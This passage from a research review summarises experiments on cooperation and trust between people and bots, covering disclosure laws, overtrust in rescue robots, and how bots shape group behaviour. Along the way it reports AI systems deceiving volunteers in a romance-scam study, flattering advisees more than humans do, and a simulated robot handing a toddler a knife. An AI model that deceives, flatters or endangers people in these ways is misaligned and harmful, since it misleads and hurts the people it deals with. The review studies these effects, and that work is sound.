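People also seemed to learn from experience with the model even when they could not talk to it. Both sides cooperated in 34% of rounds in the first three games without chat and in 52% in the last three, whereas cooperation declined in Blonski and colleagues' shorter games. One reason may be that Anwar and Georgalos's games had an 80% chance of another round, well above the stricter threshold of about 65% for their payoffs. GPT-5.2 also retaliated for more than two rounds on average when people defected, so people could learn that the gains from exploiting it did not last.

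The groups that chatted with the model played at Lancaster, while the group without chat and the group with human partners played at Birmingham. Differences between the two universities' students are unlikely to explain a jump of 35 points. They could more easily explain why people who chatted cooperated 8 points more with the model than with a human, a gap that was barely significant. People also had longer to chat with the model (two minutes, against 40 seconds with a human), to allow for the time it took to reply. The experiment is good evidence that conversation removes most of the machine penalty in long games, but not that people cooperate more with a language model than with one another.

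### When nobody can see what the bot does

People may also ignore a label if they see only what their group does as a whole. Mutzner and colleagues put 236 people in public goods groups of three humans and one bot, labelled as either a human or an AI. In each of ten rounds, every player had 100 tokens to keep or put into a shared pot, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.5 and divided equally. The bot gave everything, gave nothing, or matched the group's average from the round before.

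People gave almost the same amount with either label. Those whose groups included a member labelled "AI" contributed 0.4 fewer tokens, with a 90% confidence interval from 3.75 fewer to 2.95 more. People also cooperated about equally often under either label in a prisoner's dilemma afterward. Contributions depended mainly on what the person and the rest of the group had given in the previous round.

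Mutzner and colleagues take this as evidence that people follow a group's norms whether or not one member is an AI. But the bot's strategy made no reliable difference either. Players saw only the group's total, so they could hardly tell a bot that gave everything from one that gave nothing. The experiment shows that people responded to their group, but it doesn't show that they judged the AI by its behaviour and found it as good as a human.

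The label also had little scope to change contributions in this game, because only one of a player's three partners was an AI. Each token contributed returned 0.375 tokens to every member, so a player who did not care at all about the AI would still give the two other humans 0.75 tokens in total, compared with 1.125 if all three partners were human. Mutzner and colleagues cite another experiment in which people cooperated less when they believed that all their partners were machines. The interval rules out a large effect, but it includes a gap as small as the one that Dvorak and colleagues found in the prisoner's dilemma (g = −0.16).

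### Choosing between humans and bots

Outside the laboratory, people can often choose whom to deal with, and a bot that gets a poor reception at first may win them over later. Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners*, studied this in three experiments with 975 people. The experiments used a version of the trust game in which one player, the selector, could keep 10 points or give them to one of two candidates. The chosen candidate received 30 points and returned some of them. Before deciding, the selector could ask both candidates a question. Selectors met a new pair in each round, and in most groups half the candidates were bots running on GPT-4o. The bots had the rules of the game but no advice on how to play.

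In the first experiment, bots returned 19 of the 30 points on average, while humans in the same groups returned 11. But when selectors did not know that some candidates were bots, they chose humans in 45% of rounds and bots in 41%. Message length could have helped them, because the bots' messages were more than twice as long as the humans'. A selector who always picked the longer reply would have found the most profitable candidate in 76% of rounds, but real selectors did so in only 63%, even in the second half of the game. They attributed some of the bots' generosity to humans and some of the humans' selfishness to bots, so they expected nearly the same return from both, about 13 points from a human and 14 from a bot.

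In the second experiment of *Miscalibrated trust hinders effective partner choices in human-AI collectives*, by Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues, some groups saw an icon showing whether each candidate was a human or a bot. In the first two rounds, selectors in these groups avoided the bots, choosing them 36% of the time and humans 53%. They did not expect less money from the bots, so distrust of the bots' generosity cannot explain this. But in the second half of the game they chose bots 54% of the time and humans 39%. Selectors who saw the icons earned 2.7 points a round less than they could have with perfect choices, and those who did not see them earned 3.9 less.

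The third experiment lasted 18 rounds and produced the same reversal. Bots eventually overtook humans even without icons, but selectors in those groups also became more likely to keep their points rather than invest them. Selectors with less accurate expectations were more likely to do this.

Disclosure eventually helped bots in Jiang and colleagues' experiments but hurt them throughout in Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues'. One likely reason is that labels were more useful when people met many partners. Someone who meets strangers in every round needs the label to connect past results with the next choice, while someone who plays 50 rounds with one partner can learn how that partner behaves without knowing what it is.

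Learning was also easier in the partner-choice game. After each round, selectors saw what both candidates had been willing to return, including the one they had rejected. In the prisoner's dilemma, people who defect early never find out what steady cooperation would have earned them.

The two games also give people different incentives. A selector chooses a bot to profit from its generosity and cannot exploit it afterward. A player in the prisoner's dilemma can defect even when certain that the bot will cooperate. Experience can correct mistaken beliefs about machines, but it does not give people a reason to treat machines fairly when unfair treatment is more profitable. The bots also had different abilities, since GPT-4o could answer questions and S++ could not speak.

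### Honesty and lost cooperation

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people are told they are dealing with AI. The information must be clear and come no later than the first interaction. The duty does not apply where the AI is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person, or to some systems that the law authorises for detecting and investigating crime. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the duty's start date.

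The rule seems to cover a chatbot that negotiates with a customer, but not a person who asks a chatbot what to offer and then makes the offer herself. Dvorak and colleagues found that cooperation held up when players could secretly hand their decisions to ChatGPT, so the law may not cover one of the cases in which people have most to gain from concealment.

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues argue that the people who deal with bots should decide whether bots may hide what they are. A bot can't ask each person for permission to pass as human without revealing itself, so people would have to agree in advance to a policy of being deceived in some situations. The team compares hiding a bot's identity to auditioning orchestra musicians behind a screen, which helps the jury choose better players. But the screen also protects musicians from discrimination, and machines don't need that protection. The remaining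 reason to hide a bot is efficiency, which has to outweigh people's interest in not being deceived.

The efficiency argument for concealing that a partner is a bot is weaker than it seemed in 2019. The loss of 10 percentage points was measured with an algorithm that could not talk, and people who chatted with GPT-5.2 showed no such reluctance. Jiang and colleagues' results suggest that concealment also does harm, because people who cannot tell bots from humans misjudge both and may stop trusting either.

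Concealment also helps people only if the bot is a good partner. In Blonski and colleagues' two shorter games, the profit-maximiser earned about 46 points a round and its human opponents about 37, even though they knew what they were playing against. About half of people cooperate in the first round when they think their partner is human, so such an algorithm could earn more at their expense by posing as human. People cannot know beforehand whether a hidden bot is generous or exploitative, which is a strong reason to require disclosure from both.

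Disclosure still has a downside when people meet a bot only once and cannot learn how it behaves. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues give the example of a caller to a help desk who waits for a human even though the bot would have solved the problem sooner. A company could try to reduce such waits by publishing how often its bot solves callers' problems. Evidence about how bots behave changed people's choices in the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, whereas general advice to treat a bot like a human did not work in the experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues.

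## When do people trust a bot too much?

People trust a bot too much when they rely on it more than its abilities or motives justify. Even people who are not generous to machines may rely on them too much. Turlock Journal's *Why people in an experiment followed flawed robots into mortal danger* describes a virtual-reality experiment in which nearly three in five participants followed a robot into danger after seeing it lose its way. Overtrust in conversation is harder to measure, because people who rate an AI's advice highly don't always act on it.

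People can rely heavily on machines without being generous to them. Sharing money with a bot benefits the bot or its owner, whereas people follow a bot's directions because they expect to benefit themselves. Someone who thinks a machine knows a lot and feels nothing has good reason to take its advice but little reason to give it money. Zhou and colleagues' pooled experiments fit this pattern: people were clearly less generous to machines than to humans but took risks on them about as readily.

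### Calibrated trust

Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable and well-intentioned the partner is. *The Development of Overtrust* (Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach, 2021) applies this idea to a machine's capabilities, so that overtrust is trust that exceeds them and distrust is trust that falls short of them. In the 1980s, some paper-mill operators distrusted automatic controllers that would have helped them. Some Tesla drivers showed overtrust when they took their hands off the wheel of a car that could only partly drive itself.

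Suppose a person makes a series of yes-or-no decisions and gets 80% right on her own, while her adviser gets 70% right. If she always follows the adviser, she trusts it too much, even though it is usually right, because she makes 30 mistakes in every 100 decisions instead of 20. If the adviser were right 90% of the time and she ignored it, she would trust it too little and make 20 mistakes instead of 10.

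The weaker adviser can still be useful. If she and the adviser make mistakes independently, they agree on 62% of decisions, and when they agree they are right about 90% of the time (0.56/0.62). When they disagree, she is right about 63% of the time (0.24/0.38), so she should keep her own answer but check it if she can. She should follow the adviser only on the kinds of decision where it does better than she does. Most people don't know either percentage, so a system that reported its accuracy on each kind of decision would help.

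Whether a bot deserves trust depends on whose interests it serves as well as on its accuracy. A shopping assistant might have accurate information about every product on a website and still recommend the one that earns its owner the most. Even a customer who has checked that its facts are correct could trust it too much.

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) had participants control a simulated armed drone and distinguish enemy combatants from civilians. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. According to UC Merced's *Study*, participants changed their minds about two-thirds of the time when the robot disagreed, although the researchers had warned them that its advice could be wrong.

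Giving way this often can lower accuracy. A person who is right 80% of the time alone, and who gives way in two-thirds of disagreements with a random adviser, is right only 60% of the time. However, the researchers had described the robot as fallible but had not said it was useless. Someone unsure of what she has seen has some reason to reconsider when a second observer disagrees, so the participants erred partly because they gave the robot too much weight and partly because they didn't know how bad it was.

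### Following a robot that gets lost

In 2016, Paul Robinette and colleagues at Georgia Tech tested trust in an emergency robot in a real building. Participants followed a guide robot, and then the team staged a fire with smoke and an alarm. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* reports that people followed the robot out even if it had led them in circles or broken down a few minutes earlier. According to Ubergizmo (2016), 26 of the 30 participants followed it, two stayed in the room, and the team excluded the other two for unrelated reasons.

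CBS News reports that people began to question the robot when it made obvious errors during the evacuation itself, though some still obeyed it. In the team's earlier virtual experiments, people had not followed a faulty robot. Ullrich and colleagues suggest that real danger may increase overtrust, perhaps because frightened people want to share responsibility for the decision.

The recent experiment at the University of California, Merced, made virtual danger more convincing. The Korean news report *화재 속 로봇 말에 5명 중 3명, 비상구 외면하고 불길속으로 향했다* (홍, 2026) describes how about 300 students explored a virtual copy of a real laboratory, accurate down to a red stapler on a desk. In the fire scenario, a device around the neck gave off the smell of smoke while a heater blew warm air. In the shooting scenario, students heard screams and breaking glass.

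A robot guiding students took two wrong turns and admitted its mistakes. When the emergency began, it told them to follow it, and 59% followed it past a safe exit or hiding place toward the flames or gunfire. The share was 69% with a humanoid robot and 49% with a less human-like one. If the two groups were equal in size, the 20-point gap has a 95% confidence interval of about 9 to 31 points and corresponds to a g of about 0.46. Students who liked robots were more likely to follow one into danger.

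When the robot shut down, every student fled or hid. They evidently knew how to reach safety but had ignored that knowledge while the robot was leading them. The researchers think that stress narrows people's attention and makes them more eager to rely on others, which becomes dangerous if they treat an error-prone machine as a well-meaning companion.

Some students, knowing that a virtual fire couldn't burn them, may instead have followed the robot guide because they thought the researchers wanted them to. The shutdown doesn't rule this out, because it removed the guide along with its instructions. Students might also have followed a human guide who had taken two wrong turns, so the 59% does not show that people trust robots more than humans.

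Virtual reality is probably not the main problem. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, in *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises*, developed their virtual testbed because staging realistic crises is difficult. *Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* compared the same evacuation in virtual reality and in a real building. A fire alarm sounded while people were reading, and a robot tried to lead them to a distant, unfamiliar exit instead of a nearby one they knew. Their choice of exit, evacuation time and trust in the robot were similar in the two settings. But both evacuations were staged, so the similarity does not show what people would do in a real fire.

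People can also obey a robot too readily by staying when they should leave. UC Merced describes an experiment in which more than half of participants delayed their evacuation because a robot told them to stay. *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* raises the related risk that people will wait for a robot to arrive before they leave. A building with rescue robots could then empty more slowly than one without them.

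In calmer settings, people do become wary of a robot that makes mistakes. *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary* (Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues, 2026) describes this reaction to errors in conversation. The men who lost trust in the robot Pepper when it began to interrupt them had time to think and were in no danger.

### When a good record misleads

People can also trust a machine too much because it has always worked. Ullrich and colleagues asked 110 people to imagine a four-week safari during which a robot fed their cat at home. Each day they chose between an enjoyable trip and a dull drive to a village where they could check on the cat. The robot worked until the fourth week, when it failed three days in a row. If participants did not check during those three days, the cat died.

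Trust rose quickly as the robot kept working, and people checked less often. Demonstrations of the robot's skill and reports from other users had little or only temporary effect. Learning from experience is sensible, but a short record is weak evidence about rare failures. If a robot has an independent 13% chance of failing each day, it has about a 5% chance of getting through 21 days without a failure. An owner who has seen three perfect weeks therefore can't be confident that the daily risk is much lower than 13%.

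The cat was imaginary, and participants may have enjoyed the story of the safari more than they worried about its ending. People with a real pet might check more often. Participants may also have checked less out of habit, not because their trust had grown. Ullrich and colleagues acknowledge that using a machine is only an indirect sign of trust.

### A week of texting

Trust that grows through conversation may rest more on a feeling of closeness than on a record of good performance. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Love, Lies, and Language Models* because criminals could use AI to build the relationships that romance scams depend on. Volunteers texted two partners, one human and one AI, for at least 15 minutes each per day over seven days. They thought both partners were human. All the conversations were platonic, and the researchers revealed the deception at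 the end.

On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. About 46% installed it for the AI and 18% for the human. Volunteers also gave the AI higher scores for overall trust (p = 0.007), emotional trust and felt connection. Its scores for reliability and for trust in online communication were higher too, but chance could explain those differences.

The study is too small for a precise estimate. Only 22 of the 32 people who began it finished, so the compliance rates correspond to about ten people for the AI and four for the human. The difference is statistically significant, by an exact test comparing each volunteer's responses to the two partners, only if all four who complied with the human also complied with the AI. Those who dropped out, mostly for lack of time or interest, might have trusted both partners less.

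The two requests also differed, because the AI recommended a productivity app and the human recommended a puzzle app, each with a different reason. Some volunteers may have preferred the productivity app. The team would have had to swap the apps for half of the volunteers to separate the effect of the partner from the effect of the request. The human partners were university employees with six hours of training, so they may have been less persuasive than experienced scammers.

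The volunteers' trust was misplaced, whatever the AI's exact advantage, because they were wrong about who they were talking to. Gressel and colleagues' results suggest that an AI can win more trust than a human by the way it behaves in conversation, but because of that mistake they do not show that people trust an AI more than a human when they know it is an AI.

### Advice about a donation

People who know that an adviser is an AI may also trust it more than a human, at least in their ratings. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations but neither changes*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Before answering, participants discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5 or another participant, or received no advice. The team truthfully told those with an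 adviser which kind they had. The final sample was 572 people, including the human advisers.

| Result | AI adviser | Human adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness, from 1 to 7 | 5.64 | 4.35 |
| Rationality, from 1 to 7 | 5.82 | 4.45 |
| Sycophancy, from 1 to 7 | 5.68 | 4.81 |
| Affirmed what the participant planned to do | 87% | 47% |
| Average words per conversation | 525 | 64.5 |
| Average donation | £25.80 | £28.30 |

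Sycophancy means telling people what they want to hear. Participants rated how far the advice matched their initial opinion and reassured them about it, and a separate analysis of the conversations also found that the AI was more sycophantic. The gaps in trustworthiness and rationality are both more than 0.9 standard deviations, which is large by the usual convention, and the gap in sycophancy is 0.63 standard deviations.

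Donations did not differ reliably between the groups. People without an adviser planned to give £30.40 on average, and people with an AI adviser planned to give £4.60 less. The 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from about £10 less to £1 more, so AI advice may have reduced donations somewhat. The data are only about 2.4 times as likely if the advice had no effect as if it had one, which is weak evidence for no effect.

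Greater trust in the AI made so little difference partly because the AI and human advisers gave similar advice. When they suggested an amount, the AI's average was £36.70 and the humans' was £35.90. Maier and colleagues also asked the model for its own decision 20 times, outside a conversation with a participant, and each time it gave the full £97 to charity. In conversation, its suggestions were much closer to what participants were already considering.

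Researchers could test whether trust in an AI leads to costly choices by having both kinds of adviser recommend the same unusual amount, such as £80. If people donated more when the AI recommended it, the higher trust they reported would have affected their behaviour. The present experiment shows only that people can trust an adviser more without behaving differently.

The AI's advantage may also partly reflect how little effort the human advisers made. Only 64% of participants with a human adviser believed it was human, but the large differences in ratings remained when Maier and colleagues looked only at those who did.

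### Ratings, requests and money

Trust ratings, compliance with requests and choices that require a sacrifice can therefore diverge. In the texting study, the AI received higher ratings and more compliance, but people only had to install a free app to comply. In the donation study, the AI received much higher ratings, but this didn't change how people divided real money. The students in the Merced experiment obeyed a robot that had given them reason to doubt it, perhaps because they were frightened rather than because they judged it reliable.

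The difference could be due to what people must give up to comply with each request, but it could also be due to their prior views. People often have firm views about how much they give to charity, while few have firm views about a puzzle app. An adviser has more influence over someone who has not yet decided. In Maier and colleagues' experiment, the amount people intended to donate before the conversation strongly predicted their final decision.

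AI advice can change choices that involve money. Maier and colleagues cite an experiment by Leib and colleagues in which human and AI advice to be dishonest increased dishonesty equally. They also cite Babin and Chauhan, who found that human advice made people more prosocial in economic games than AI advice did. People may be more willing to follow a machine's advice when it gives them an excuse to benefit themselves than when it encourages generosity.

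A company can't rely on a satisfaction survey to find out whether its customers trust a chatbot too much. It would learn more by having the chatbot occasionally give wrong advice in a safe test and recording how often people follow it. It would also need to record how often they reject good advice, because people who reject all advice would pass this test.

### Attention, fluency and agreement

Chatbots have several features that could make people trust them more without making the chatbots more reliable. The evidence that these features increase trust is stronger for some than for others, partly because conversations usually combine them.

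Constant attention was one likely reason for the AI's success in the texting study. Volunteers called it a good listener and sent it 70% to 80% of their messages. A friend's attention is some evidence of goodwill, because the friend gives up time to provide it. A program can give the same attention to thousands of people at little cost to its owner, whatever the owner intends. But the researchers did not vary attention separately, and people may have written more to the AI because they already trusted it. An experimenter could set the same limits on how often and how quickly the human and the AI reply, then see whether the gap in trust shrinks.

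The effect of **fluency** is even harder to isolate. In the donation study, ChatGPT wrote about eight times as many words as the human advisers, but it also gave more facts about the charity and explained its recommendations more often. Those are good reasons to trust an adviser if the facts are correct. Length alone is probably not enough to earn trust, since the wordier bots in Jiang and colleagues' first experiment were no more popular than the humans.

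Fluent text can mislead people about what a machine can do outside conversation. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five of Anthropic's Claude models on everyday situations, first in writing and then with the models controlling a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved safely in writing, but Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations with the robot. Someone who had only talked to the model would have had little warning of this. The researchers designed the situations to expose failures, so the result doesn't show how often this would happen in homes.

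There is somewhat better evidence that **agreement** increases trust. In the donation study, people who found their adviser more sycophantic also trusted it more, with a correlation of 0.22 for AI advisers and 0.38 for human ones. This doesn't show that agreement causes trust, since people who like an adviser may remember it as more supportive. Even if agreement were the cause, it would explain only part of the AI's advantage. People rated AI advisers 0.63 standard deviations more sycophantic than human ones. Multiplying that by either correlation predicts a trust gap of about 0.14 to 0.24 standard deviations, compared with the observed gap of 0.92.

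Maier and colleagues also cite a 2026 paper in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues, which reports that sycophantic AI reduces people's prosocial intentions and makes them more dependent on it. Those intentions might not predict whether people make real sacrifices for others, as the donation study illustrates. Cheng and colleagues also found more sycophancy in AI than in humans, but Maier and colleagues note that most of the human answers came from Reddit, where people expect to argue. Maier and colleagues made a fairer comparison, with live human advisers, and still found a large difference.

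Agreement may also make people less alert to manipulation. Participants who thought their adviser was more sycophantic were less likely to think it had tried to manipulate them. The correlation was almost the same for AI (−0.41) and human advisers (−0.40). An adviser with bad intentions would have good reason to agree with people at first.

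## How do people treat one another when a bot joins their group?

A bot can change how the people in a group treat one another, even if they hardly think about the bot. In some experiments, simple bots helped people coordinate, get away from selfish partners or talk to each other more. In others, people worked less hard beside a machine, or contributed less to a group whose other members might be asking AI for advice. Bots mostly helped when they removed an obstacle between people, and mostly did harm when they took a person's place or made the other people seem more distant.

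### Bots that make useful mistakes

A group can fail even when all its members want the same thing. Shirado and Christakis (2017) studied this kind of failure in *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, in which 4,000 people played an online colouring game. Each game had a network of 20 positions, and each player could choose green, orange or purple at any time. The group succeeded when no two connected players had the same colour. Players saw only their direct neighbours' colours, and their pay depended on how quickly the group finished within the five-minute limit.

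Nobody in this game gains by letting the others down, but groups still get stuck. Suppose Ann and Ben are neighbours and both are green. Each also has an orange neighbour and a purple one, so neither can avoid a clash by changing colour. The group needs someone to make a move that looks pointless. If Ann switches to orange, she clashes with her orange neighbour, Cara, instead of with Ben. But Cara may now have no green neighbours, in which case she can turn green and end the clash.

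In most sessions, the team replaced three of the 20 people with bots, which made a decision every 1.5 seconds. A bot usually picked whichever colour reduced clashes with its neighbours, but some bots chose at random 10% or 30% of the time. The team also varied whether it placed the bots in the positions with the most neighbours, in those with the fewest, or at random.

Bots that chose at random 10% of the time and held the best-connected positions cut the median time to solve the game from 232 seconds to 103. The other eight combinations of randomness and position made no reliable difference. Testing nine combinations makes it more likely that at least one will appear to work by chance, so the successful result is less certain than its p-value of 0.015 suggests. But it is consistent with the results from groups without bots, which solved the game more often when their best-connected members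 sometimes made moves that added clashes.

The bots also changed how people played with one another. Bots that never chose at random made the people around them more rigid, so clashes that no single player could fix lasted longer. Bots that chose at random 30% of the time unsettled the whole network. When bots did so 10% of the time, well-connected people experimented more and people at the edges of the network experimented less. Such clashes then ended sooner, even between people with no link to a bot.

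The more randomly the bots behaved, the less satisfied players were with their neighbours. In Scientific American's *Pushy AI Bots Nudge Humans to Change Behavior*, Christakis compares these random errors to genetic mutations, which can save a species when its environment changes.

The team repeated the colouring game with 340 people who knew they were playing with bots, and these groups took about as long as the others. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues, by contrast, found that labelling a partner as a bot reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Incentives may explain the difference, because a player in the colouring game gains nothing by taking advantage of a bot.

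### Bots that help people leave selfish partners

In many groups, members can gain by free-riding on the others. *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (Shirado and Christakis, 2020) had networks of 16 people play a public goods game for 30 rounds. In each round, players chose either to pay 5 cents per neighbour to give every neighbour 10 cents, or to pay nothing. After each round, a few randomly chosen players could add or drop a neighbour, knowing whether that person had just cooperated.

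The team gave each person one bot as an extra neighbour. Some bots cooperated every time, and others played tit for tat. Neither kind prevented the usual decline in cooperation in this game. Other bots always cooperated and also offered their human neighbour an extra chance to change partners, which the person could refuse. The table shows the average share of people who cooperated, with eight groups of each kind.

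| What the bots offered | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| No bots in the group | 65% | 36% |
| A change of partner chosen at random | 67% | 68% |
| A new link to a cooperator | 70% | 32% |
| A chance to drop a defector | 60% | 79% |

Extra chances to change partners were enough to prevent the decline in cooperation, even when the bots chose them at random. When the bots targeted defectors, cooperation ended 11 percentage points higher than with random selection. These groups happened to start with less cooperation than the others, so their rise from 60% to 79% may overstate the effect.

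Dropping defectors makes cooperation cheaper. A player with five neighbours, two of whom cooperate, pays 25 cents to cooperate and receives 20. If she drops two of the defectors, she pays 15 cents and still receives 20. She could still earn more in that round by defecting, but people cooperated more when a larger share of their neighbours did. Cooperators gradually formed clusters and began to earn more than defectors, and some defectors started to cooperate. Bots that offered new links to cooperators instead helped defectors attach themselves to cooperators, who then became less willing to cooperate.

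Bots that targeted defectors also worked when people knew which neighbours were bots and which offers came from them. In a further experiment, a single bot with five neighbours increased cooperation among 16 people. It cut its ties with defectors and sought out cooperators. It offered them the chance to drop any defectors among their neighbours, and once they had none, it introduced them to more cooperators. By the end, more than half of its offers were introductions, which had backfired in the first experiment. They probably worked this time because the bot made them only to cooperators whose neighbours all cooperated.

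Shirado and Christakis describe the method as a form of ostracism. In the game, the bots had accurate records of who had defected, and anyone who lost partners could start cooperating in the next round. A workplace program that helped people avoid uncooperative colleagues would sometimes wrongly label someone uncooperative, and that person might never find out why colleagues avoided them.

### A robot that shows weakness

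Bots can also change how people talk to one another. In *Vulnerable robots positively shape human conversational dynamics in a human–robot team*, Traeger, Strohkorb Sebo and colleagues (2020) had 51 groups of three people play a tablet game with a small humanoid robot. In each of 30 rounds, the three people and the robot each built part of a railway, and the group succeeded only if all four did their part correctly. In some groups, the robot ended each round with a vulnerable remark, such as an admission of a mistake, a personal story or a joke. In others, it made a neutral remark about the task or stayed silent.

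People with the vulnerable robot talked for an average of 254 seconds over the whole game, compared with 124 seconds for those with the neutral robot and 120 for those with the silent one. They spoke mostly to one another. They also described their groups as more positive and more fun, but not as more supportive.

Traeger and colleagues think the robot's remarks made people more comfortable speaking. In a game where one person's error makes everyone fail, people may keep quiet to avoid embarrassment. If the robot admits a mistake first, the next person risks less by admitting one. Somebody then answers, and the conversation grows. The timing partly supports this explanation. As the game went on, the time people spent responding to each other grew faster with the vulnerable robot than with the neutral one, but not reliably faster than with the silent one.

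These results cover how long people spoke and how they felt about their group, not how many railways they completed, so they do not show that more talk led to better teamwork.

A robot's encouragement can replace some of the kindness that people would otherwise show one another. *The Influence of Robot Verbal Support on Human Team Members* describes teams made up of two insiders, one outsider and a robot that encouraged the outsider. The outsider spoke more, but the insiders gave the outsider fewer signals that they were listening, such as "uh-huh", perhaps because they felt that the robot was already making the outsider welcome.

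### Working less hard beside a robot

People may put less effort into a team when a machine replaces one of its members. *Rac(g)e Against the Machine?* (Corgnet, Hernán-González and Mateo, 2019) tested this with an assembly-line task for three workers. Each worker filled in one colour of a pattern on a computer and passed it on. Some teams had two people and an automated worker that participants knew as a robot. The researchers programmed it to produce as much as an average person, so that its teammates had the same financial reasons to work hard as people in all-human teams.

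Some teams received team pay, in which each worker earned a third of the value of the team's output. Suppose a worker produces something worth $3. She earns $1, and so does each of her two colleagues. If she cares only about herself, the work is worth $1 to her. If she values a colleague's dollar at 50 cents, the work is worth $2 to her when both colleagues are people, but only $1.50 when one is a robot whose earnings she doesn't care about. An altruistic worker therefore has less reason to work hard beside a robot, although her own pay is the same.

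Social pressure should work in a similar way. Corgnet and colleagues assume that people do not want a co-worker further down the line to see them reducing that co-worker's pay. People feel no such pressure when a robot takes the co-worker's place.

Neither motive should matter much under piece rates, because each worker earned money only for her own output and slacking did not reduce anyone else's pay. Envy might still matter, because people may work harder to avoid earning less than a human colleague but not care whether they earn less than a robot.

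Corgnet and colleagues found that people who worked with a robot produced less than people who worked only with other people, especially under team pay. They also measured the workers' altruism and envy with standard tests. They conclude that a lack of altruism and social pressure explains the drop under team pay, and that a lack of envy plays a crucial role under piece rates. The evidence about motives is weaker than that about output, because the researchers could randomly assign workers to a robot but could not assign how altruistic or envious they were.

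A company that replaces one of three workers with an equally productive machine could therefore lose output if the other two slow down. The loss might be smaller if the machine's share of the pay went to a person. Von Schenk and colleagues found that people shared much more with a machine when they knew a person received its earnings.

In *Prosocial behavior among human workers in robot-augmented production teams*, Gorny and colleagues (2023) found a more encouraging result with real industrial robots. They ran their experiment in a learning factory, a small production line that universities use for teaching. One person worked at the first of three stations and another at the last, making a part for electric motors that open car windows. At the middle station, either two visible robots did the work, or a transfer station performed the same steps while the robots were hidden and switched off.

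Afterward, participants played a bully game, which is a dictator game in which a player can also take money from the other person. People who had worked with the robots treated their human co-worker somewhat more generously, though Gorny and colleagues call the evidence only suggestive. One possible reason was that people valued earnings less when a robot had helped to produce them. To test this, the team asked how much money participants would accept for a chocolate bar they had earned. People who had worked with the robots asked for a little less, but the difference was not statistically significant. They also held the robots less responsible for the result than themselves and their human co-worker.

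The two experiments are compatible. Corgnet and colleagues measured effort during the work, while Gorny and colleagues measured sharing after it. The robot in the first experiment also replaced a person, whereas both kinds of team in the factory had two people. A worker may put less effort into a team that includes a machine and still feel closer to the other human in it.

### Knowing that others may ask AI

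AI can affect a group without joining it. In *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI* (Atella-Suri and Kube, 2026), 241 people played two games online in groups of four. The main comparison involved 161 people who were not allowed to use AI. About half learned that no one else in their group was allowed to use it either, while the others learned that some members of their group might use it to make their decisions.

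In the public goods game, each player had 20 tokens, and every token in the common pot returned 0.4 to each member. People contributed 9.5 tokens on average when nobody could use AI and 7.4 when others might.

They then played a weakest-link game, in which each player divided 20 hours between a private project and a group project. An hour on the private project earned one coin. The group project paid every member 1.6 coins for each hour that the least generous member gave. If everyone gave 20 hours, each player earned 32 coins. If one player gave nothing, those who gave 20 hours earned nothing. Nobody gained by giving less than the rest, so the difficulty was trusting that everyone would give a lot.

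Atella-Suri and Kube found that people gave fewer hours when others might use AI (10.4 rather than 12.6). They had predicted the opposite, because they expected an AI to recognise that high effort is worthwhile. The differences in both games are fairly small (g ≈ 0.3), and each 95% confidence interval runs from about zero to 4.4, so the true effects could be negligible.

In the public goods game, people expected others to contribute about the same amount whether or not those others might use AI (7.3 and 7.8 tokens), so they did not seem to fear free-riders. But when others might use AI, they thought the group would consider a lower contribution appropriate (6.6 tokens rather than 8.6). A weaker norm therefore explains the drop in contributions better than distrust does. In the weakest-link game, people expected less effort from others who might use AI. They also felt less close to people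 who might use AI (5.0 on a scale from 1 to 11) than to people who could not (6.2).

Whether it makes sense to be wary of group members who consult an AI depends on which AI they consult. Atella-Suri and Kube asked each of two chatbots 100 times for advice on the public goods game. ChatGPT 5.3 Instant recommended contributing nothing 95 times. Gemini 3 Fast did so 43 times, but recommended contributing everything 54 times.

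In this experiment, people who learned that others might use AI also learned that they had to obey a ban that might not apply to everyone. They may have given less because the rule seemed unfair, not because of the AI. Researchers could test this by replacing AI with something that has no social meaning, such as a calculator. In the public goods experiment by Mutzner and colleagues, where one group member had an AI label but nobody faced such a ban, the label made almost no difference.

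Shen, Karpus and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Asymmetric AI Assistance on Decision-Making in Social Dilemmas*, studied unequal access more directly. They analysed data from 484 people who played a trust game or a prisoner's dilemma in pairs. In some pairs, one player could ask a chatbot for advice, and both players knew who had it. Access to the chatbot did not reliably change cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, players with the chatbot cooperated 28% of the time, compared with 48% of players in the same role without it. The difference was not statistically significant, but with only about 50 people in each group, a real effect could easily have gone undetected.

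Access to AI changed what people thought of one another. When only the first player in the trust game had the chatbot, 53% of second players expected that player to cooperate, compared with 82% when neither player had it. People rated the game least fair when the chatbot helped the second player, who already had the power to take everything. The average fairness rating was 53 out of 100 in that case and 64 when neither player had help. Giving AI to the more powerful side may therefore cause more resentment than giving it to the weaker one.

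### Letting agents decide for the group

People can also send agents to play on their behalf. *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas* (Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2021) used a game that resembles the problem of preventing dangerous climate change. Six players start with 40 units of money each and can contribute 0, 2 or 4 units in each of ten rounds. If the group contributes at least 120 units in total, everyone keeps what they have left. Otherwise, there is a 90% chance that everyone loses it. If all six players contribute 2 units every round, they reach the target exactly and keep 20 units each.

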